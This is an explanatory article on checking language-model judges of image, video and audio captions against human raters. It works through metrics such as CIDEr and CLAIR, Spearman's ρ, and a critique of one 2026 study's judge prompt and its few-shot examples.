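# Checking a language model judge of captions against human raters who read only text

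## How a language model scores a caption, and how its scores are checked

A captioning system takes an image, a video or a sound recording and produces a short text describing it. One test run can yield thousands of these texts, too many to read carefully, so developers score them automatically. They compare each machine-written description, the candidate caption, with a reference caption, a description of the same material that they treat as correct. Developers long used a formula for this comparison, but now they often put both captions into a prompt and ask a large language model for a score. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. To check whether its scores are reliable, they usually have a few people score a sample of the same captions and measure how closely the people and the judge agree.

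Captioning a sound differs from transcribing speech. A caption may need to convey, among other things, the source of each sound, the character of any music, the emotion in a voice and the order of events (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *AudioCapBench*). People usually write the reference captions, and different people describe the same thing differently. In an example from *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), one annotator wrote that a bald eagle sits on a perch, and another described the same photograph as a large bird standing on a tree. Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 sentences per image because they found that five did not show how most people would describe it. AudioCaps and Clotho, the two standard collections of captioned sound, have five captions per clip.

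### Counting shared words

The older formulas count shared words. BLEU, which came from machine translation, computes the fraction of the candidate caption's n-grams (runs of consecutive words, commonly one to four) that also occur in a reference. ROUGE computes the fraction of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate.

CIDEr, the measure that Vedantam and colleagues proposed, adds weights. It reduces every word to its stem, then multiplies the frequency of an n-gram in the sentence by a measure of its rarity: the logarithm of the number of images in the dataset divided by the number whose references contain that n-gram. The word "a" turns up for nearly every image and so counts for almost nothing, while "eagle" counts for a lot. Each sentence becomes a list of weights $g$, and for n-grams of length $n$ the score of a candidate $c$ against $m$ references $s_1, \dots, s_m$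 is the average cosine similarity:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

The final score is the mean over $n = 1$ to $4$.

Weighting the words does not help when two captions share none. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a system writes "fireworks exploding" where the reference has "multiple explosions going off". Stemming does not help either, since a standard stemmer cuts "exploding" to "explod" and "explosions" to "explos", so the score is zero. METEOR, a measure of the same family, also matches synonyms, which fixes some of these cases. The opposite error is just as easy to produce. "A dog barks while a man laughs" and "a man barks while a dog laughs" contain exactly the same words, so they match perfectly when single words are counted, even though they describe quite different recordings.

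In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that BLEU and ROUGE were still used as main indicators, typically alongside newer measures that could have replaced them.

### CLAIR and what followed

*CLAIR* (Chan, Petryk and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model instead of a formula. It gives the model the candidate and reference captions and prompts it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that both describe the same image. The model replies with a number and a brief reason, and dividing the number by 100 gives a score between 0 and 1. The prompt includes no image, no rubric and no in-context examples (worked cases with scores that show the model how to mark).

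One candidate caption in their tests described a cyclist in a helmet and yellow jersey, while the references described a man in a green shirt riding with a drink in his hand. The model's stated reason for its score was that both texts included a bicycle but differed in the details, so they might or might not describe the same picture. The model compares only the texts, so an error in the references carries over into the score.

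On Flickr8K-Expert, a set of 5,822 image captions with expert ratings, Chan and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how many pairs of captions two scorers rank in the same order with how many they rank in opposite orders. BLEU on n-grams up to four words reached 0.308 and CIDEr 0.439. CLAIR reached 0.616 with GPT-3.5 and 0.627 when they averaged the scores of three models. The human experts agreed with one another at 0.736. The gain was smaller on 500 images from MS-COCO, another captioning dataset, where CIDEr reached 0.262, CLAIR with GPT-3.5 0.296, and the three-model average 0.374. When people had chosen between two correct human-written captions, CLAIR matched their choice only 52 to 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Chan and colleagues also tried the prompt on Koala and Vicuna, two open-weight models of the time, but the scores agreed poorly with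 people's. A good result therefore applies to a particular combination of prompt and model, and a developer who changes the model needs to check agreement again.

The method needed changes to work well on sound. Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *CLAIR-A*, ran the original on pairs of sound captions from Clotho, and it matched people's preference in 62.3% of pairs. FENSE, an older measure that compares numerical representations of whole sentences and checks for fluency errors, matched it in 75.7%. Ties were part of the problem. On the harder kinds of pair, the model scored both captions zero over 31% of the time. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompt to give up to 90 points for the accuracy of the sounds and up to 10 for grammar and detail, and they added a fraction of the FENSE score to break ties. The new prompt matched people's preference in 68.3% of pairs with no tie-breaker, 77.6%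 with ties broken at random, and 79.7% with the FENSE score added. Most of the improvement over the new prompt alone therefore came from no longer counting a tie as a miss, and about two points came from using FENSE to break ties instead of chance.

Most later judges split the score into parts. *Rigel* (2026) lists G-VEval and HarmonicEval, which score image captions from several perspectives; G-VEval also handles video. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each sound caption separately for accuracy, completeness and absence of invented content. They ranked 13 systems by the average score but did not report a comparison with human raters. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives captions of video with sound two scores from 0 to 1, for how faithfully they match the reference on sound and on vision. Smaller models sometimes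 do better than large language models. *BEiTScore* (2026) describes scorers 20 to 60 times smaller that, on nearly all of six benchmarks, agreed with human ratings of image captions better than several judges built on language models did.

### The check against human raters

Researchers usually check the judge by asking people to score a sample of the captions it has scored, without showing them its scores. They then average the people's scores for each caption and correlate the averages with the judge's scores.

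Studies vary in what they show people and what they ask them to do. For the MS-COCO captions, three crowd workers rated each one from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Vedantam and colleagues instead showed workers three sentences and asked which of two was more similar to the third. These workers never saw the image, though some said they had been imagining the scene. *VELA* (2025), which concerns long image captions, also measured how well individual people agree with the ratings in the dataset. Its own measure agreed with those ratings much better than individual people did on fluency, slightly better on how descriptive a caption is, and worse on relevance, by 6.6 points of correlation on one test set and 0.3 on the other.

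Some checks compare whole systems instead of single captions. In *MMAC* (2026), four LLM judges and a team of human annotators each scored the output of eight sound-captioning systems on a tenth of the benchmark. The five rankings were nearly identical (Kendall's W was 0.981, where 1 means identical rankings), although some judges gave higher scores than others.

Most papers that use an LLM judge don't compare its scores with human scores. Yang and colleagues found that under 1% of text-generation papers used an LLM judge before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. By 2025, the share using human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers, or about one in three of those that used an LLM judge, compared it with human scores. These figures are approximate because language models extracted them from the papers. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with the models in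 88.9% of cases on whether a paper made this comparison.

### Spearman's ρ by hand

A common coefficient for the last step is Spearman's ρ, which compares orderings. Rank the captions by the judge's scores, from 1 for the lowest upwards, and rank them again by the human scores. Captions with equal scores share the average of the positions they occupy, so two captions that tie for third and fourth place both get 3.5. Spearman's ρ is then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. With $r_i$ and $s_i$ for the two ranks of caption $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\bar s$ for their means,

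$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

It is 1 when the two orderings are the same and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, the expression reduces to a shortcut with $d_i = r_i - s_i$ and $n$ captions:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a judge and a group of raters scored five captions like this (the numbers are invented):

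| Caption | Judge | Rank $r$ | $r-3$ | Human mean | Rank $s$ | $s-3$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.70 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.70 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| D | 0.40 | 2 | −1 | 0.60 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.10 | 1 | −2 | 0.20 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The mean rank is 3 in both lists. The products of the paired deviations from that mean add up to 6.5. The squared deviations add up to 9.5 for the judge and 10 for the raters, so ρ = 6.5 / √95 ≈ 0.667. The shortcut formula would give 0.675, which is slightly wrong because B and C are tied.

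A difference of 0.01 would have broken that tie and changed ρ. If the judge had given B 0.71 instead of 0.70, ρ would be 0.8. If it had given C 0.71 instead, ρ would be 0.5. ρ depends only on the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them, and with five captions a single swap changes it a lot.

Kendall's τ is lower than Spearman's coefficient on the same data. The judge and the raters agree on the order of seven of the ten caption pairs and disagree on two, and the judge ties the captions in the remaining pair. Corrected for ties, τ is 0.53. The 0.616 that Chan and colleagues report for CLAIR is also a τ, so it isn't directly comparable to a Spearman coefficient.

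### Steady scores and correct scores

Measurement theory, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies to LLM judges, distinguishes reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. A judge that gives a caption 0.8 today and 0.5 tomorrow is unreliable. A judge that gives it 0.8 every time is reliable, but the score may still reflect something other than what its users care about. For example, a program that returns the number of letters in a caption is perfectly reliable but close to worthless as a measure of the caption's fidelity to a recording.

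An LLM judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers to questions three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters (Spearman's ρ was 0.258 for LLaMA and 0.303 for Qwen). Disagreement among the raters is very unlikely to explain this, because their scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. (Tiwari's title uses "reliability" for agreement with people, which in the terms above is evidence of validity. Researchers use the word in different ways.) Both models are old and small, so the low correlations are weak evidence about the judges that researchers would choose today, but consistent scores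 from a newer judge would still not show that it agrees with people.

Exact repetition is also weak evidence that a model's scores are good. Chan and colleagues set CLAIR's model to pick the most probable continuation at every step, and a model run that way will largely repeat its scores whether or not they are any good. A harder test is to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues had judges compare two answers, then swapped the order of the answers. Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models of 2025, did so in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Under the method in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), researchers first run a test of this kind by varying the wording of the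 judge's prompt. They compare the judge with people only if its scores stay stable.

Steadiness of that kind is only half of validity as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and must change it when a small edit alters that quality. For a caption, changing "a dog barks" to "a dog is barking" should leave the fidelity score where it was, and changing the dog to a fox should lower it. Among judges that scored at least 0.90 for steadiness, the paper reports 0.945 for steadiness and 0.319 for response to real changes.

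Agreement with human raters is less direct evidence of validity. It relies on what measurement theorists call convergent validity, the idea that two instruments measuring the same quantity should give similar readings. For the argument to hold, the human scores must themselves be reasonably good measurements. When Feng and colleagues gave people the swapped-order test, people's verdicts were inconsistent on about a third of the harder pairs. The agreement must also come from the quality being measured. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only the surface form of the answers, and these reproduced 55 to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbot answers.

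## One validation study from start to finish

Some language models can describe a video and its soundtrack in text. In April 2026, Selvakumar and colleagues at the University of Maryland asked whether such models use the sound or guess it from the picture. Ordinary videos can't settle this, because a model that sees a dog can often report barking correctly without using the sound. So they gave half of their videos an unrelated soundtrack, asked the models to describe what they saw and heard, and had an LLM judge score the descriptions.

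Existing tests did not suit the study. AVHBench asks about particular events in a clip whose picture or sound is meant to mislead the model. In the category where the picture should mislead, models answered 75.6% of questions correctly with the video and 73.0% without it, so the picture was not misleading them. Free descriptions avoid this weakness, but they have no answer key, and there were many of them. Some of the experiments repeated the captioning while blocking the model's access to picture or sound at one layer after another. With 250 videos and about 30 layers, a single pass would produce some 7,500 captions.

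### Building the 500 videos

The videos came from AudioCaps, whose recordings are ten-second YouTube clips. Each clip in the study has five sound captions. According to *Automated Audio Captioning* (2022), only the validation and test clips in AudioCaps have five captions, while the training clips have one. The study therefore probably used those two smaller sets, which have 495 and 975 clips according to *Mitigating Audiovisual Mismatch in Visual-Guide Audio Captioning* (2025). The crowd workers who wrote the AudioCaps captions received word and video hints along with the audio, whereas Clotho's annotators heard only the recording.

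AudioCaps has no visual descriptions, so Selvakumar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write one for each video and corrected them by hand where they thought it necessary. They found the scenes fairly simple and GPT-4.1 generally accurate, but they don't report how many descriptions they corrected. One description is of a black bird on a wire, its beak open as if singing, against a blurry, overcast sky.

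The factual half of the data consists of 250 videos with their own sound. For the counterfactual half, the researchers needed soundtracks that nobody could guess from the picture, and they used the captions to find them. They ran every caption through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the lists for each clip's five sound captions, then compared each average with the list for each video's visual caption using cosine similarity, which CIDEr also uses.

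The researchers then used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal matching, to assign each video a different soundtrack so that the total similarity over all pairs was as low as possible. They kept the 250 least similar pairs and swapped the audio tracks. The video of the bird on the wire, for example, got audio of a man talking over running water and tapping noises.

The selected pairs have a reported similarity of about 0.498. That number means little without a comparison, since embedding models often assign unrelated texts a similarity well above zero, and the supplement has no corresponding figure for videos with their own sound. The printed examples are more convincing. They also show that some videos appear in both halves, once with the original sound and once with the replacement.

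### What the judge reads

The judge is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight text model from Alibaba. It receives neither picture nor sound. Each candidate caption appears in two separate prompts, one with a reference caption for the sound and one with a reference caption for the picture.

The sound prompt tells the judge to score how accurately the candidate describes the audio compared with the reference, ignoring anything visual and taking points off for invented sounds. The vision prompt reverses the roles of sound and vision, but also accepts a high-level description of the key details, so a score of 0.7 for vision doesn't mean quite the same as 0.7 for sound. Both prompts ask for a precise number between 0 and 1 and a reason for it. They define the points on that scale only through four in-context examples, whose scores are meant to bring the judge's scoring into line with people's.

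The supplement prints a dozen captions with their scores. In one video, a small white dog chases a chicken around a yard, and the reference for the sound lists a rooster, a dog yelping and barking, and a man who laughs and then speaks. The caption from VideoLLaMA 2.1, one of the models under study, included barking, growling and clucking but not the man. The judge gave it 0.8. When the same video was paired with the sound of typing on a keyboard, the model's caption still included a barking dog, and the judge gave it 0.0. In a third case, the caption from another model, MiniCPM-o2.6, described crinkling plastic, while the reference described a man speaking as paper is crumpled. The judge gave it 0.5, and its stated reason was that the speech was the main source of sound.

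These scores are easy to follow, though another reader might well have chosen different ones. Missing the man lowered the score by 0.2 for the farmyard recording and by 0.5 for the paper recording. That difference is defensible because there was more to hear in the farmyard, but the written instructions contain no rule for weighing one sound against another.

Qwen3-32B also belongs to the same model family as Qwen2.5-Omni, whose captions the study mainly analyses, and a judge may favour the style of a related model. This bias would have little effect on the central comparisons, which are between captions from the same model under different conditions. It would be more likely to distort a ranking of Qwen2.5-Omni against its competitors.

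### Two students and 200 captions

For the human study, Selvakumar and colleagues took 200 samples, 100 from each half of the data. Two graduate students familiar with audio-visual material independently gave every caption two scores from 0 to 1, one for sound and one for vision. This produced 800 human scores to compare with 400 from the judge. The students got a brief introduction to the judge's rubric and could ask about anything unclear.

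The human raters read the candidate caption and the reference captions for the sound and for the picture, without watching or hearing the videos. Selvakumar and colleagues say they chose this method because it scales and is consistent with the automated evaluation.

The number of clips is a weak reason for having the raters read only text. Two hundred ten-second clips would take each rater about 33 minutes to view, which is short compared with reading 200 captions and their references and giving each caption two scores. Consistency is a better reason. If the raters had heard the recordings and disagreed with the judge, the cause might have been either the judge's reading or a faulty reference caption. When both work from the same kind of text, a disagreement is about the reading. However, an error in a reference caption can distort the judge's and the raters' scores in the same way, so comparing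 the scores will not reveal it.

Spearman's ρ between the human ratings and the judge's scores was 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for vision. Selvakumar and colleagues call this strong alignment, but don't discuss why vision came out lower. One possible reason is that the vision scores were closer together, so that small differences of opinion could change their order. In the printed examples, the vision scores all fall between 0.7 and 0.88, while the sound scores run from 0.0 to 1.0. But these are only six hand-picked captions for each, and scores for the 200 captions in the human study may have been more spread out.

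### What the scores went on to support

With the judge in place, the study could put a number on the models' hearing. Qwen2.5-Omni's captions had an average fidelity score for sound of about 60% on factual videos and 23% on counterfactual ones. (The percentages are scores between 0 and 1 multiplied by 100, so 23% does not mean that 23% of the captions were right.)

The paper also describes the relative drop as "up to 56%", which doesn't match these averages. A fall from 60% to 23% is 37 percentage points, or about 62% of the starting value. Rounding can't explain the difference, because a 56% drop ending at 23% would have to start at about 52%. The 56% might be the drop for another model, but then "up to" would be wrong, because the drop for Qwen2.5-Omni is larger. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since the drop is steep by either figure.

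A low score on counterfactual videos could mean that the model never registered the sound. To test this, Selvakumar and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. It takes the model's internal representation at each position of the audio input and passes it through the matrix that normally produces the output words, which shows what words the representation is closest to. Many of them named the actual sounds, such as a drill, an engine or a keyboard, sometimes in Chinese. These are the results for the three models they tested this way, beside the fidelity of the captions that the models wrote for counterfactual videos:

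| Model | Sound decoded from internal representations | Sound fidelity of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.4% | 23% |
| MiniCPM-o2.6 | 75.4% | 22.1% |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9% | 34.1% |

They conclude that the models pick up much of the sound but leave it out of their captions. But the two columns measure different things. For MiniCPM-o2.6 and VideoLLaMA 2.1, the supplement labels the decoding figure "recall", the share of real sounds that appear in the decoded words. Wrong sounds do not lower recall, and a long audio input has many positions where a right word might appear. The fidelity score does fall when a caption includes invented sounds, though perhaps not by much, since an example in the prompt gives 0.80 to a caption that names the only real sound and adds a false one. So some of the 38-point gap for Qwen2.5-Omni may come from the difference in measures, but it is hard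 to say how much without scoring the decoded words and the captions in the same way.

The judge matters most in the experiments that block parts of the network. Selvakumar and colleagues cut off either the picture or the sound from the words being generated, using a nine-layer window that they moved through the network one layer at a time, and had the judge score the new captions. On factual videos, blocking either one lowered sound fidelity by only about 10%, since the model could fall back on the other. On counterfactual videos, blocking the sound in the last layers lowered sound fidelity by up to 50%, and blocking the picture there raised it by about 50%. They infer that the picture interferes with the model's use of the sound late in the network.

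They describe the fidelity after that 50% rise as approaching the factual level. But a 50% rise from 23% gives about 35%, well short of 60%. The description would fit a starting point nearer 40%, which is possible because these experiments used a prompt that asked only about the sound, and a model may do better when it isn't also describing the picture. The printed examples don't separate the effect of blocking the picture from the effect of changing the prompt. In the video with the dog, the chicken and the typing, the score rose from 0.0 to 1.0 after the picture was blocked, but the prompt had also changed from asking what the model sees and hears to asking only what it hears.

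Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, dispute where the merging happens. When they cut off the text's access to both picture and sound from layer 31 onwards in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at about 42%. They did not examine the judge's scores.

Evidence that doesn't depend on a judge also supports the broader finding that these models rely on the picture. Selvakumar and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was built from, which cannot process sound. They gave Qwen2.5-VL the video and Qwen2.5-Omni's caption so far, then checked which word it predicted next. For words describing sounds, its first choice matched Qwen2.5-Omni's word 66% of the time, and its top three choices included that word 85% of the time. Some of this overlap would be expected even if Qwen2.5-Omni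 were using the sound, because the comparison includes factual videos, where the sound can reasonably be guessed from the picture, and because the earlier words of a sentence make the later ones easier to predict. *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* (Sudheer, Li and colleagues, 2026) used yes/no questions that a program can mark, and found that another model, InternVideo2, was 60.1% accurate overall but only 27.8% accurate when picture and sound conflicted. However, about 92% of the correct answers in the conflict set were "no", so a tendency to answer "yes" would produce a similar drop.

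### What the supplement leaves out

The account of the human study takes up two short paragraphs, and the supplement published with the paper at CVPR, a computer vision conference, added nothing to the April version. The account doesn't report inter-rater agreement, although two people scored every caption and the calculation would have needed no new data. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether the 0.732 for vision reflects disagreement between the judge and the raters or between the raters themselves. The account also gives no confidence intervals for the coefficients.

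The study also doesn't report separate correlations for factual and counterfactual captions. The average sound scores of the two groups are far apart, so part of the 0.816 correlation could come from the judge scoring counterfactual captions lower as a group. Correlations within each group of 100 would show how well the judge orders captions of the same kind. The experiments that block parts of the network depend on this ordering, because they compare captions for videos in the same group.

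Selvakumar and colleagues also don't explain how they got a single coefficient from two raters, and the method can make a real difference. Suppose the judge and two raters scored four captions as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Caption | Judge | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Raters' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
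| D | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each rater disagrees with the judge about one neighbouring pair, so each has a ρ of 0.8 with the judge, and the average of the two coefficients is also 0.8. Pooling the eight human scores into one list, with each judge score entered twice, gives 0.88. Averaging the raters' scores first cancels out the two disagreements and gives 1. All three calculations are reasonable, but they measure different things. Averaging the scores first is common practice, and if that was done here, 0.816 describes agreement with the two students' average scores, and agreement with either student alone was probably lower.

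It is also unclear where the 200 captions came from. The supplement calls them generated captions, without naming the model or the prompt, or saying whether any came from a network with blocked connections. Captions from such networks can be odd, and one printed example begins a sentence with a doubled "the". If all 200 came from Qwen2.5-Omni working normally, the correlations are weaker evidence about the judge's scores for the other models, and weaker still about its scores for captions from networks with blocked connections.

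Finally, the raters and the judge may not have read the same references. According to the supplement, the students had the reference captions for both sound and picture, while each of the judge's prompts includes only one reference caption, for one modality. A student scoring the bird on the wire could see that the man and the running water didn't belong to the picture, and so could recognise a counterfactual video and expect the model to fail on it. The judge had less information because it was given only the sound reference and the candidate caption.

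It is also unclear how the five sound captions per clip were used. The description of the students' material refers to "captions", which may mean all five for each clip or may be plural only because there were 200 samples. The judge's prompt has a single slot, and every sound reference in its examples is one short sentence. Selvakumar and colleagues don't explain whether they picked one caption, joined the five or scored against each in turn. Suppose one annotator mentioned only an engine and another also mentioned wind. A judge given only the shorter reference would take points off a candidate caption that included the wind, but a student who had read both would not.

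## What scored examples in the prompt do to a judge

The in-context examples are the judge's only guide to what a score of 0.5 means, whichever reference it receives. Selvakumar and colleagues describe these examples as calibrating the judge with human judgement. Researchers use "calibration" for at least three different things, and we can learn little about one from evidence about another.

### Three meanings of calibration

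Selvakumar and colleagues use the word for showing the judge scored examples, which doesn't change the model itself. The examples come before the new caption in every prompt. A language model tends to continue a text in line with what came before, so its score for the new caption tends to follow the pattern of the examples. Researchers call a prompt with examples few-shot and a prompt without them zero-shot.

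Calibration can also mean correcting the judge's scores afterwards. The researcher compares a sample of them with human scores to find a rule for converting the judge's scores to the human scale. If the judge scores 0.2 higher than people on average, the simplest rule is to subtract 0.2.

In statistics, the word usually concerns confidence. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. For a model that states a confidence $p$ with each answer, the condition is

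$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A fidelity score of 0.7 means that the caption matches the reference fairly well, not that the judge has a 70% chance of being right. CLAIR's score is closer to a measure of confidence, because the judge is prompted to rate how likely two captions are to describe the same image. A researcher could check whether about 80% of the pairs that score 80 do describe the same image.

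Spearman's ρ depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 0.2 from every score could not have changed the correlations in the captioning study, though it would have changed the average fidelity scores. Examples can change both the correlations and the averages, because they can alter how the judge weighs a missing sound against an invented one, and so which of two captions scores higher.

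### How an example can change a score

Scored examples can show a judge what the ends of the scale mean. Language models often avoid low marks. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) plots scores for translations on a scale from 0 to 6. The models mostly used the top of the scale, while people spread their scores more widely. A worked example with a score of 0 shows the judge that it can give that score and what kind of caption deserves it.

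Examples can also show the judge how much to deduct for a mistake. An instruction to penalise invented sounds doesn't specify whether to deduct 0.05 or 0.5 for one invented sound, and a single scored case narrows that down.

The same mechanism may do harm by making a number that appears in the prompt more likely in the answer, whether or not it suits the new caption. If every example scores between 0.25 and 0.8, the judge may compress its scores into that range. Compression alone doesn't lower ρ if the captions stay in the same order, but it can produce ties between captions that people would rank differently.

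### The eight examples of April 2026

These are the examples in the two prompts, with the captions shortened:

| Prompt | Reference caption | Candidate caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Drilling, music, a man speaking | A drill, but also birds, rustling and a sigh | 0.25 |
| Sound | A man laughs, then a baby cries | A baby who may be crying, unclear background noise | 0.5 |
| Sound | A vehicle engine runs smoothly | An engine hums, with wind outside | 0.80 |
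| Sound | An engine revs repeatedly | An engine starts up with a loud rumble | 0.70 |
| Vision | A pigeon walks on grass and takes off, and the camera follows it | Pigeons on grass, some flying, with trees and a building | 0.9 |
| Vision | A baby looks at an adult and gradually becomes distressed | A baby looks at the person holding it and may be crying | 0.8 |
| Vision | A man enters an office, is startled, raises his arms and looks around | A man walks through a room with a desk, a clock and a checkered floor | 0.6 |
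| Vision | The same office scene | A person stands in a well-lit room, looking to one side | 0.0 |

The sound prompt has no example at either end of the scale. Its lowest example, at 0.25, is slightly above the average score of Qwen2.5-Omni's captions on counterfactual videos, so many of those captions probably scored lower than any example in the prompt. Only the drilling example resembles a counterfactual video, with pigeons in the picture and a drill on the soundtrack. The other three describe sounds that fit the picture.

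The judge still gave scores at both ends of the scale in the printed cases, but the prompt doesn't show what a caption needs for a 1.0. One caption that scored 1.0 described paper crumpling and tearing while a man spoke excitedly. The reference mentioned only a man speaking as paper crumpled, so a strict reader might have lowered the score for the tearing.

The examples also imply inconsistent deductions. If a perfect caption scores 1, adding wind lowered the score by 0.2, which is labeled a moderate penalty in the attached reason. Describing the engine as starting up instead of revving repeatedly lowered it by 0.3, but this is labeled a relatively minor omission. In the drilling example, the candidate named one of three real sounds and invented three others, yet it got 0.25. Scoring only the share of real sounds named would give 0.33, so the three inventions together lowered the score by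 about 0.08. No simple rule produces all these numbers, so the judge has to estimate which example a new caption most resembles.

The vision prompt does include an example at the bottom of the scale, but the caption scored 0.0 there is partly correct. According to the explanation for that score, the candidate correctly described a person in a room. A caption describing a beach would be further from the reference but could not score any lower. The example is also hard to reconcile with the prompt's instruction to accept an accurate high-level description. No vision example scores between 0.0 and 0.6, so the judge must infer how to use more than half the scale.

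#### Reasons that don't fit their references

Each example comes with a reason for its score, and some of the vision reasons rely on details that aren't in the reference caption. According to the reason for the pigeon example, the candidate can be excused for leaving out snow patches and differences in the birds' colour, and its phrase about a pigeon walking may refer to spinning or rolling. The reference doesn't mention snow, colours or a rolling bird. It does mention the camera following the pigeon into the sky, which the reason leaves out.

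The office example has the same problem, though less obviously. Its reason praises the candidate for accurately describing the man's clothing, the clock, the bulletin board and the checkered floor. None of these appears in the reference, so nobody could confirm them from the two captions alone.

Whoever wrote these reasons had probably watched the videos or worked from longer descriptions. The researchers may have replaced the reference captions after scoring the examples, since they corrected some of GPT-4.1's descriptions by hand. Either way, the judge gets a score based on different facts from those in the reference.

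The scored examples could affect how the judge treats details missing from the reference. In the vision prompt, a plausible detail that the reference lacks counts as accurate, while in the sound prompt, wind that the reference doesn't mention counts as invented. A judge that follows the vision examples would be lenient about unlisted objects, which would push many scores towards the top. That would fit the narrow range of the printed vision scores and might help explain the lower correlation for vision, though there are too few scores to establish this.

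Seven of the eight candidates also happen to be chatty and end by asking what the user thinks, while the eighth, the vision caption that scored 0.0, is a plain description. A judge could wrongly learn from this to mark plain descriptions down. The printed captions from VideoLLaMA 2.1 and MiniCPM-o2.6 suggest that it did not do this much, because they are plain too and still scored well on vision.

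#### Who set the scores

Selvakumar and colleagues don't say where the example captions came from or who scored them. If several people scored them independently and the researchers averaged the results, the examples would bring some human judgement into the prompt. If one researcher chose the scores, the examples would reflect that person's taste. If a language model drafted the scores and reasons, the examples would mainly pass on that model's tendencies, unless someone checked them carefully.

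They also don't report the correlations without the examples, so the published figures don't show whether the examples helped. Running the judge again on the same 200 captions without the examples would have tested this with only 400 more prompts and no new human scores.

### Agreement with and without examples

Other researchers have made that comparison, mostly on tasks other than captioning. Van den Burg and colleagues used 29 tasks, such as rating the coherence of a summary, the quality of a translation or the seriousness of a medical question. They measured how often a model chose exactly the same label as a human rater. Their few-shot prompt added one example for each label, taken from cases on which the human raters agreed.

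The examples barely changed average accuracy, which rose by 0.8 percentage points for Claude-3 Sonnet and 1.1 for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4 for Llama-3 70B. Accuracy on individual tasks changed much more, in both directions. Mixtral's rose from 39% to 86% on one test of coherent reasoning and fell from 69% to 12% on the consistency of summaries. Claude-3 Sonnet improved on 15 tasks and got worse on 13. Without one task, the fluency of summaries, its average accuracy would have fallen.

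Those models date from 2024, and van den Burg and colleagues took their prompts from an existing benchmark without trying to improve them. Newer models show a similar pattern. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. It tested whether a model can stand in for one human rater without noticeably lowering agreement among the raters. The models passed in 75 of 201 combinations of model and dataset without examples, and in 71 with five examples.

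The total again combines models that changed in opposite directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from passing on 13 of 20 datasets to 16, while GPT-5.6 Luna went from 7 of 17 to 5. A researcher who had tried only one of these models would have drawn a confident conclusion about examples that depended on which model they tried.

One of the datasets, Flickr8K-Expert, consists of image captions, and CLAIR's developers used it too. Here the judges saw the image. Omar and colleagues formed panels of three ratings per caption, replaced one human rating with the model's, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Panels of people alone reached 0.87. Adding examples raised the figure for seven of the ten models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for two:

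| Model | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.74 |

This result is the closest of these to the captioning study, and it is mildly encouraging. Models that started far below the human panel gained the most, and the strongest had little room to improve. The comparison is still indirect because these judges could see the picture, unlike the judge of April 2026.

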